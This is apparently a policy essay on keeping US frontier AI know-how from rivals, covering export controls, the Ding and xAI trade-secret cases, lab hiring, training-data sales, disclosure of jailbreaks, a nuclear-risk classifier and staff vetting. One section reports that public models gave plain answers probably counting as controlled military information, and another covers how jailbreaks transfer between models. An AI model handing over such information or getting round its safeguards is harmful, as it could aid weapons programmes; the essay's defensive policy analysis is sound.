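If BIS required a licence before any US person could help train a frontier model for a company based in China, an American engineer who left a San Francisco lab for such a job in Shanghai would need one. Investigators could rely on evidence about his job, as they did with Suntek. The rule would also cover his colleague from the earlier example, the Chinese citizen on a work visa, but only until she flew home, because anyone in the United States counts as a US person. The deemed-export rule, by contrast, restricts what colleagues can tell her before she leaves.

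BIS came close to this in May 2025. On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it warned that Americans might need a licence for any contract, service or job that they knew could help train AI models for companies based in China or another embargoed country. The warning applied only to models intended for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and a Chinese lab that sells a general-purpose chatbot could plausibly say its model was for neither. To cover all frontier training, BIS would have to stretch its existing powers again, as it did with chips, or ask Congress for more authority.

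A work restriction could prevent much of the personal contact that both Collins's laser builders and the Shenzhen team relied on, but it could not stop an American at a San Francisco lab from explaining a failed training run to a friend in Shanghai over the phone. Trade secret law would still govern that call unless BIS listed the technology.

How much the rule restricts liberty depends heavily on how many jobs it closes off. An American barred from training frontier models for Chinese companies can still work in San Francisco, London or Tokyo. If the rule covered every foreign lab, he could work only for a handful of American employers, which could use that to hold down his pay. Travel limits restrict liberty more because they burden people who never intended to change jobs. They would also be hard to impose on a whole profession in the United States, where the Supreme Court has treated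 the right to travel abroad as part of the liberty the Constitution protects.

Recruitment would suffer too, though probably less than under a ban on foreign staff. A Chinese researcher deciding whether to apply for a green card would have to consider that it would bar her from some of the best jobs in China. She might not care if she expected to stay in California. But if her parents were in Beijing and she wanted to be able to return, she might stay on her visa, because the restriction would end when she gave it up, or go to a lab in Canada instead.

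A time limit would make the restriction easier to accept. California does not generally enforce non-compete agreements, so even a one-year federal restriction on joining Chinese labs would be a big change for staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Details of a training run lose value quickly as methods improve, and many might be out of date after a year. An engineer's judgment would lose much less value in that time. Liang's was apparently still worth a great deal to SMIC eight years after he left TSMC.

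## Employees who left AI companies with knowledge or files

An engineer who moves from one AI lab to another takes most of what she knows with her, usually without breaking any law. But the two best-documented cases of secrets leaving an AI company concern copied files. Linwei Ding copied files before he resigned from Google, and xAI accuses Xuechen Li of doing the same. Both cases are probably unrepresentative, because copying a file leaves a record that remembering its contents doesn't.

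### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Ding, a Chinese citizen living in California, in 2019 as a software engineer working on the software that runs its AI data centres. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found that he had stolen trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine for training large models. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The department does not list model weights among the stolen secrets.

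The original indictment alleges that he got past Google's leak-detection software by pasting text from internal files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A Zhisuan document quoted in the indictment began by saying "we have experience" with Google's computing platform. Ding seems to have been offering investors his own expertise as well as Google's technology, but prosecutors based the theft charges on the Google documents.

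Google discovered Ding's uploads only after he resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days after his resignation, the company learned that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. The Wire China reports that this information came from a tip. Security staff then checked his network history and found uploads dating back 19 months. They also reviewed camera footage that showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China, according to the indictment described in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Google already had the network records and footage, but apparently nobody had a reason to check them earlier.

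The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application for a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he offered to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but overturned the espionage convictions in August. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. The evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

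In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In 2020 a judge in the same district sentenced Anthony Levandowski to 18 months for taking Google's self-driving car secrets (Justice Department, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*).

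Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the incubator that funded it, and three related companies, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. There is no public sign that Zhisuan ever built the supercomputer.

A deemed-export licence would probably not have stopped Ding. Google gave him access to confidential information for his job, so the company would have applied for a licence if any of it had needed one. Officials would have reviewed the résumé of an engineer with no known dealings with a Chinese start-up until 2022. The Justice Department gives his nationality but does not say whether he had a green card, which would have exempted him from the rule. Sending controlled chip designs to China would have been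 an ordinary export. The Commerce Department helped to investigate, but prosecutors charged no export offence.

A clearance requirement would have excluded Ding, who was not a US citizen, along with every other foreign engineer on the team. For a citizen, the most useful part of the system would have been the duty to report foreign travel and business interests. Ding allegedly spent five months in China in 2022 and 2023 raising money for the first start-up. A clearance holder would have had to report that or lie about it, though Google could ask its staff the same questions without government help.

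### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, now belongs to SpaceX. Its case against Li consists of allegations, which no court is known to have tested at trial. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI says that Li joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, helped to train Grok and had access to every part of its technology. On 25 July 2025 he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares on the same day. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

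xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of security logs, even though Li had renamed and compressed the files and deleted his own system logs. That was 17 days after the upload, much faster than Google, but ten days after Li's last day at work. According to xAI, he admitted taking the files in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, and then failed to provide the password to the account where he had put them. His lawyer told the company that he did not remember it.

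Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reports that on 2 September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI involving generative AI. Li's lawyer had conceded that the judge would issue an order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The temporary order is not a finding that Li stole anything. The lawsuit and an FBI investigation were still under way in mid-June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

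xAI describes Li as a Chinese citizen living in California who "purports to be a permanent resident of Canada". If BIS had listed the technology behind Grok, the deemed-export rule would presumably have treated him as Canadian despite his Chinese citizenship.

The rule also would not have required a licence for Li to explain Grok's training to an American at OpenAI, the rival xAI was worried about, because it restricts only what foreigners receive. Classification would have made that conversation illegal unless the American was cleared to hear it, but it would also have kept Li from working on Grok.

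### The suit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) reports that she found no plausible allegation that OpenAI had induced a theft or misused any secrets, but let xAI revise its claims. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether anyone had taken xAI's files.

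xAI amended its complaint and lost again in June, this time without permission to try again. Lin reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). That matters a great deal for tacit knowledge, since a new colleague's experience is most useful when people can ask her about it.

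If the case had continued, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used the secrets. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects this to be one of the hardest questions in such cases. If a lab copied a rival's mix of training data, for example, the finished model would contain billions of numbers and no recognisable trace of that mix. Investigators could still search the lab's code and messages, but only if a judge allowed the case to reach that stage.

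### What California lets people remember

California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872. The current statute voids any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, except in a few cases, such as the sale of a company. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court rejected even narrow restraints on employees. Since 2024 the law has also covered agreements signed in other states.

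Under the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, courts in some states can block an employee's move even without a non-compete agreement, if the new job would inevitably lead the person to use the old employer's secrets. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), which represented OpenAI, argued that xAI was relying on this doctrine and that California does not recognise it. The firm was arguing for its client, but a California appeals court did reject the doctrine in 2002. The federal trade-secret statute that xAI used also prevents a judge from stopping someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows.

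An engineer who memorises her former employer's exact data recipe and types it out at her new job has misused a trade secret, just as if she had emailed it to herself. But she may use her general skill and experience. If she remembers that a particular setting ruined a training run, the exact number may be a secret, but she is free to use her instinct to lower that setting when the error rate jumps. Employers mostly sue over files because few people could say exactly where a secret ends and general skill begins.

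The alleged copying was therefore crucial in Li's case. Judge Lin's order kept Li away from the work OpenAI had presumably hired him to do, much as a short non-compete would have. xAI could justify the order with its security logs and the admission it says he made. If he had left with only his memory, xAI would have had very little evidence.

Employers in Britain have more freedom to delay a departing employee's move to a competitor. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers in London on paid leave for up to a year before they could join one. The company evidently thinks their knowledge will stay valuable for about that long.

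### Hiring between labs

Lawful moves are far more common than court cases. In June 2025 Meta announced a new AI group with 11 recruits, most of them from OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In January 2026 two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a company started by former OpenAI staff, returned to OpenAI.

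AI researchers from China or of Chinese descent are among the most sought after, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Engineers Emerge as Prized Assets in Silicon Valley’s AI Race* (2025). Public accounts rarely specify whether they are citizens, green card holders or visa holders, so it is impossible to tell how many of these moves a deemed-export rule could have affected. No such rule affects them at present, because BIS does not list the technology. If it did, the new employer might need a licence before a recruit on a visa could start work, but the rule would not stop her from telling her American colleagues everything she remembered.

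Large pay offers suggest that experienced people have something a rival cannot get from papers and chips, but they do not show how much of it is knowledge of the last employer's methods. Meta may have been paying for what its recruits would invent next, or simply to weaken OpenAI.

An engineer's move from OpenAI to Meta does not directly give China anything, but it means the same knowledge can also leak through Meta's staff, visitors and computer systems. Classification could limit that risk, because a cleared engineer who changed jobs could discuss the old project only with people authorised to hear about it. It would also end much of the ordinary exchange of knowledge that has benefited California's technology industry.

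### What the published recipes leave out

How quickly rivals copy a new method gives some indication of how much secret know-how matters. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and the finished model, R1, in January 2025, just over four months after the o1 preview. OpenAI's announcement had told outsiders that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, was central to o1. That clue and the knowledge that the approach worked may have helped rivals more than any stolen file would have.

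DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper describing its training, including two approaches the company had tried and abandoned. This was unusually generous, because rivals can use reports of failed experiments to avoid wasting computing power. But DeepSeek left out the training data and code, and within days the AI company Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct them. Even a detailed paper was not enough for an experienced outside team to repeat the work directly.

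In 2022, Meta published the log it kept while training a large language model, OPT-175B, a rare public record of such work. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over about two months. When training became unstable, engineers went back to an earlier saved version, lowered a setting called the learning rate and tried again. The log shows what they did, but readers have to work out for themselves when the same remedy would be a mistake. Labs have since automated much of this routine work and can use their own models to diagnose many faults, so the log is a better guide to the kind of judgment involved than to how much of it engineers still need.

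Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. If he is right, the most valuable knowledge may be easy to write down and remember, unlike the tricks of Collins's laser builders. An engineer could leave with such a secret without copying anything. However, Amodei was arguing for government help against espionage, which gave him an incentive to emphasize the value of secrets. xAI had a similar incentive when it claimed that Li's files could save a competitor billions of dollars.

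### Other explanations for rivals' progress

The opposing view is that former employees contribute little, and that rivals owe most of their progress to computing power, open papers and distillation. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and he did not complain about a shortage of ideas. China's commerce ministry, responding to the sanctions over Ding, credited the country's progress to long-term research and said that stolen trade secrets had nothing to do with it. The ministry would have reason to deny theft even if it had occurred, but no public evidence connects a major Chinese model to files or know-how taken by a former employee of a US lab.

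Published papers are the easiest of these routes to judge, because trade-secret law does not protect what a company has published and the EAR ordinarily excludes it. A security clearance would matter only if officials had classified the work before publication.

Distillation is more contested. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the White House has accused China of doing it on an industrial scale. Distillation works without anyone leaving a lab or copying a file. A deemed-export licence requirement would not stop a customer in Shanghai, and an ordinary export licence requirement could do so only if model replies counted as technology, which is doubtful. Trade-secret law may not help either. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* says that weights and secret training methods can clearly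 qualify as trade secrets, but that it is an open question whether answers from a public service can.

The opposing case is persuasive about how rivals catch up. A lab that is a few months behind can study papers and released models, and it knows which goals are achievable. The case is weaker on how a lab gets ahead, because a lab can't learn a method nobody else has used by reading papers or distilling a model. Distillation also teaches a model to imitate another model's answers without revealing why the original developer's earlier attempts failed. A former employee would be most valuable to a rival that already has plenty of chips and wants to reach or pass the frontier.

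### Training data sold to Chinese labs

Some know-how reaches Chinese labs through companies that openly sell it. AI labs buy much of their specialised training data from contractors, who hire people such as programmers, doctors and accountants to write problems, with model answers and rules for marking an AI's work. Dagher writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026) that US firms also sell such data to Chinese labs, and that policymakers ignore this trade while restricting chips. He links the trade to the success of Chinese models such as Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in July 2026. The link is plausible, but K3's performance alone cannot show how much American data contributed to it.

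A good dataset records tacit knowledge in a file. An accountant who marks hundreds of an AI's attempts at a tax return records judgment that she might struggle to explain in general terms. Most of this knowledge is the accountant's, not the lab's, but contractors also learn what data labs order, which can reveal which abilities a lab is trying to improve and how it trains them. When Meta bought 49% of the data company Scale AI in June 2025, Google reportedly planned to stop using Scale, and customers worried about exposing their research plans to Meta.

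A company that sends data to Beijing is making an ordinary export, so the deemed-export rule does not apply. The data might count as technology for developing a model, but BIS lists no such technology, so the seller would not normally need a licence. Dagher argues that existing law is enough to stop the sales. BIS could send is-informed letters to the main contractors, as it did to Anthropic. BIS's May 2025 warning about helping to train military models might also cover a few of the sales.

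Trade-secret law would not stop a contractor from selling data that it owns. A US lab could forbid in its contract the resale of anything made to its order, and sue over a breach. It would have more trouble objecting if the contractor hired the same accountants to write new problems for a Chinese customer. Security clearances would be impractical for freelancers, many of whom live abroad and work for a few weeks at a time. A licence requirement would be much easier to enforce on sales than on conversations, because a sale involves a customer, an invoice and a file.

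## Secrets about AI safety

A lab ordinarily guards its know-how because it loses part of its lead when a rival learns how it trains its models. That reason is weak for some safety knowledge. If a rival learns how to stop its own model from helping someone build a biological weapon, the lab loses very little and everyone is safer. The case for secrecy is much stronger for anything that would help an attacker defeat a model's safeguards.

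### Who gains from secrecy

Labs have good reason to hide the details of their safeguards, such as what a filter looks for and how suspicious a request must be before the filter blocks it. The engineers who maintain the filter need these details, and so do outside testers, who can find its gaps much faster if they know how it works. Customers do not need the details, but secrecy can also hide a weak filter, so customers and officials have a fair claim to the results of independent tests, even if they never see the design.

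An unpatched weakness needs to stay secret only temporarily. In ordinary software, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately, gives it a fixed time to fix the flaw (often 90 days), and then publishes. This works less well for jailbreaks, because a lab may never fully fix the flaw and the same method may work on other companies' models. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere found that attacks designed on open models also worked on several closed ones. They warned the companies before publishing.

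The results of biological, nuclear and cyber tests are harder to handle, because one report can contain both a conclusion the public needs and dangerous instructions. Officials and other labs need to know if a model could guide a beginner through making a weapon. The transcript showing this should go to very few people, mainly those fixing the model and the specialists who can judge whether its answers are right. In a cyber test, the owners of any vulnerable software also need the details so they can repair it.

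Methods for making a model behave well, such as training it to admit mistakes, are a kind of training know-how. They are of little use for attacking a model. Labs have mostly commercial reasons to hide them, since a model that reliably follows instructions is also a better product. Other labs, including Chinese ones, need these methods because a badly behaved model can do damage far from the country that built it. Sharing them has a drawback, since a government could use them to build a model that censors more obediently, but labs have already published many of the main ones.

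BIS does not specifically list any of this knowledge, but a catch-all rule offers some protection. According to CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, the EAR have for more than 30 years prohibited exports of any US-origin technology, listed or not, by someone who knows it would support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Explaining an unpublished jailbreak to a foreigner known to be building such a weapon may therefore already be illegal. But the rule depends on what the speaker knows, so it would not cover a careless conversation.

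### Answers that count as controlled technology

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that BIS may control what a model writes even if it lists neither the model nor its safeguards. The legal definitions of controlled information depend on its content and do not require a human author. If a schematic for a missile guidance system is controlled in a leaked document, it is also controlled in a chat window, and showing it to a foreign person is an export.

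The institute tested the idea with an expert who used to classify such information for the State Department. They asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions, without any jailbreak, about several categories of military items controlled under the ITAR, the State Department's arms-export rules. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The institute has not disclosed which categories it tested, to avoid giving anyone a guide.

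Nobody built anything to check that the answers were accurate. This matters legally as well as practically, because a wrong design, even one stated confidently, is arguably not information needed to make the item. The exclusion for published information is another obstacle, since models learn largely from public text. Khawam and Schnabel reply that a model can combine scattered facts into something no source contains, and that a private answer to one user is not a publication. Their first point is persuasive when the model works out something new, but less so when it assembles published facts that a patient reader could have found in a library.

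Khawam and Schnabel consider the developer the exporter, at least for closed models, because it decides who gets access. Civil penalties for export violations do not require fault, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked its model. The company would also have to know each user's nationality, which Anthropic could not check when the June order arrived. When they wrote, neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs.

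The same argument applies to a lab's own staff, who may use models that are more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. A test for weapons knowledge checks whether the model will give a forbidden answer, and if it does, the lab may have released controlled technology to the tester. If the Chinese engineer in the earlier example runs the test and the answer explains how to produce a listed toxin, her employer may have made an unlicensed export to China, even though no colleague told her anything.

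This kind of release is at least much easier to trace than an explanation over lunch. Khawam and Schnabel recommend that labs record staff's prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a log of opened files would miss information that a model generates on request.

### Biological tests and arms-export rules

These rules probably cause the most trouble in biological testing. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how testers write questions about weapons, set the model long practical tasks and hold extended conversations with it. The prompts, the answers and the final report can all contain controlled information. Many of the best specialists are foreign, and a lab may need permission to let a Canadian employee or a European academic read the results.

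Permission can take a month or more, while labs try to finish testing within weeks. A lab still waiting for permission can delay the release, use only Americans and green card holders for the tests, or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorisations covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a test that a lab cancelled for this reason, so it is hard to tell how much testing the rules have prevented.

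The burden depends on which department's rules apply. The Commerce Department controls proprietary information on producing dangerous pathogens and toxins, but often requires no licence to share it with citizens of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The State Department controls information on biological agents designed or modified for military use, and requires authorisation to share it with almost any foreigner. Its exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia do not cover biological agents.

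The State Department is especially strict about China. Its policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, according to Just Security, whereas Commerce rarely refuses a deemed-export licence. The State Department also counts every citizenship a person has ever held, not just the latest. If a test produced controlled biological information, members of the same team could be in very different positions:

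| Member of the testing team | Commerce's rules (EAR) | State Department's arms rules (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or green card holder | No licence | No licence |
| British citizen on a work visa | Often no licence | Authorisation required |
| Canadian citizen who used to be a Chinese citizen | Often no licence | Policy of denial |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Licence required | Policy of denial |

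A lab often cannot tell before a test whether a model's answer will fall under Commerce's rules or the State Department's. Khawam and Schnabel therefore suggest keeping Chinese nationals away from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but not from the models in general. The restriction seems tolerable because few people need to run these tests. It could still be awkward after a test, since an engineer who repairs a filter usually wants to read what got through it.

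Americans face a different uncertainty, because the EAR forbid them to provide any service they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think the rule should not apply to honest testers, who are trying to prevent such weapons from being made. BIS had not confirmed this when they wrote, so a cautious researcher might avoid the most revealing questions.

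Bloomfield and colleagues want both departments to exempt approved organisations that test with specialists from low-risk countries, keep records and accept audits. They also acknowledge that the present law is useful in one way, because fear of liability for a public model's answers gives companies a reason to test. The exemption looks worthwhile, since a few identifiable people see a dangerous answer during a test, whereas an untested model could give the same answer to anyone who signs up. However, it would do little for Chinese staff, because it might cover only countries that officials consider low-risk.

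### A nuclear filter built with government help

Anthropic's staff could not judge which answers about nuclear weapons were dangerous without knowing information that is classified by law as Restricted Data. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US nuclear weapons programme, has staff with the necessary clearances, and it began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024.

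In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had developed a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. They tested it on invented prompts, partly because Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations. The classifier was about 96% accurate in these early tests, though real conversations are messier. Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East.

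NNSA did not have to teach the engineers how a bomb works. This is probably the best available example of the clearance system helping an AI lab, since the secret stayed with people already cleared to know it. Public accounts do not make clear whether foreign engineers at Anthropic could see the list.

The arrangement suited nuclear weapons because the government already had the sensitive knowledge and decades of practice in dividing it up. Labs usually know more about jailbreaks than officials do, so there may be no cleared expert to consult. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but another lab would still need a government's help to decide what its filter should look for.

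### Britain's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading labs' models before release, with the labs' agreement. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico. An official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

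Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only some US organisations could use the model. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

The official's explanation makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because anyone with early access could exploit a flaw before the software's owner fixed it. That risk would justify giving American defenders a head start of a few weeks. But outside testing is most useful before release, while the lab can still change the safeguards, and a long American review could leave the British no time to test. The official also said the policy applied "because they're American companies", which has little to do with whether British testers would leak anything.

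The administration reversed its position within three weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American labs can again give models to the institute before release.

The White House apparently made a request instead of using export law, though labs that remembered the June order had good reason to agree. If the institute used the models remotely, BIS's opinions on cloud software would have made an ordinary licence requirement hard to justify. Under Khawam and Schnabel's theory, however, the lab exports any controlled answer that appears on a screen in London.

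Existing rules could allow much of this. Britain belongs to the Australia Group, and the Commerce Department has an exception for foreign agencies that work with the United States or an allied government on biodefence. For information covered by the arms rules, the State Department can authorise repeated transfers to a named recipient over several years, so a lab could apply once instead of before each new model.

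### The confidential framework

Outsiders could not easily tell whether the request to withhold models followed a written rule, because the administration's framework for new models is confidential. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to design this voluntary framework. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that they also had to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

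*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House said it had met the August deadline for the framework but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would use the framework. Large companies have read it, but most open-source developers have not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described those pages as revealing the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made in the lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

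Two days after the Telegraph's report, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still said that outsiders could not tell whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The reversal suggests that it does not bar sharing outright, at least with Britain. But officials may have made an exception that they could withdraw. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the executive order itself as giving the US government an exclusive preview before any trusted partner. Other allies will want to know whether labs may share models with them. Germany decided in June to set up its own testing institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

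Classifying the test questions is reasonable, because a lab that had seen them could train its model to do well or badly on them. But that is a poor reason to hide which models are covered or whom a lab may share them with. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold, based on computing power or abilities, so that developers know whether they face a review.

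Classified results could also cause trouble inside a lab. If government testers found that a model could break into a certain kind of system, they might be allowed to share the details only with staff who have clearances. A foreign engineer who had built the safeguards might learn that they had failed but not how.

### Warning other labs

A jailbreak for one model may work on another, so a lab that keeps a jailbreak entirely secret leaves its competitors' users exposed. Labs have made some effort to avoid this. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the findings.

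The danger of disclosing a weakness more widely depends mainly on how fast the developer can respond. Anthropic had a new filter for Fable 5 ready within three weeks. But the developer of an open model cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded, so publishing a weakness could help attackers for as long as anyone uses those copies.

Biologists have found a decent compromise for a similar problem. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and researchers discovered that AI had created gaps in the screening. They worked privately with the companies on a fix before publishing in Science, and left the most sensitive data with an organisation that checks who is asking for it. The researchers worked at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, so a rule limiting such work to Americans would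 probably have excluded some of them.

Since June 2026, labs have had another reason to keep their models' weaknesses secret. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5, and Commerce responded by restricting the whole model. A lab that reports a weakness in its own model, or lets a competitor look for one, might now prompt officials to do the same. Fear of restrictions could suppress more findings than fear of attackers does, unless officials promise labs a reasonable time to fix a weakness before restricting the model.

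Chinese labs do not belong to the Forum, but Americans use their open models. If Anthropic found a jailbreak that also worked on one of those models, current rules would let it warn the developer without a licence, provided the warning contained no controlled weapons information. If BIS put safety secrets on the control list, Anthropic would probably have to apply for a licence before sending the warning, and perhaps wait two months for it.

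## Personnel vetting at AI companies

A lab that wants to keep a jailbreak or a training method secret has to decide which employees to trust with it. The leading labs now screen and monitor their staff, often with help from former intelligence officers, and the government has offered to assist. Vetting applies to people rather than files, so it is a natural way to try to protect knowledge that nobody has written down.

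### What the companies do now

In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the engineer wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The charge is still an allegation, but if it is true, someone already employed at OpenAI thought its staff's conversations were valuable enough to risk prison for.

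Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff began complaining to senior leaders and the board about lax security controls before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Two people told Reuters that the company had begun to change its approach.

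Futurism reports that OpenAI uses fingerprint readers at its offices and a practice called "information tenting", which limits how many employees know about a sensitive project and where they may discuss it. Tenting is one of the few measures at any lab that restrict conversation. It resembles the need-to-know rule for classified information, except that a manager decides who needs to know.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation of several companies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and a former FBI agent runs its corporate security. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. According to its privacy notice for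 applicants, Anthropic vets them after deciding to make an offer.

Anthropic also told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities. Careful pre-hire screening can catch some of them. The company warned that foreign states or competitors might also pressure employees after they join, which that screening cannot detect.

The best public view of Google's monitoring comes from the Ding case, in which the company checked its records only after he resigned. Labs seem to have learned that staff need to review such records. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that, according to the workforce data company Revelio Labs, Anthropic had recruited for 33 insider-threat jobs by November 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI for 22, up from nine. In one advertisement, OpenAI seeks a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance. In early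 2024, it wanted only three years' experience for a similar job.

Some security specialists recommend going further by looking into employees' finances and social lives, or even giving them polygraph tests, Huxiu reports. Federal law prohibits most private employers from requiring a polygraph. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers concluded from the arrest that companies should give fewer employees access to sensitive information.

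### The government's offer

A private company cannot search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant has worked for a foreign security service. President Trump offered labs some help on 5 June 2026, a week before Commerce sent its first letter to Anthropic. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and improving data-centre security.

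The memorandum does not define that assistance. Officials might only advise a lab on what to ask applicants, or they might check names against classified records and recommend whom to keep away from the weights. Checking names would be far more useful to the lab, but also more troubling for the employee. Someone who is refused a clearance ordinarily receives an explanation and can appeal, but NSPM-11 does not give those rights to an engineer who loses an assignment because of a confidential recommendation.

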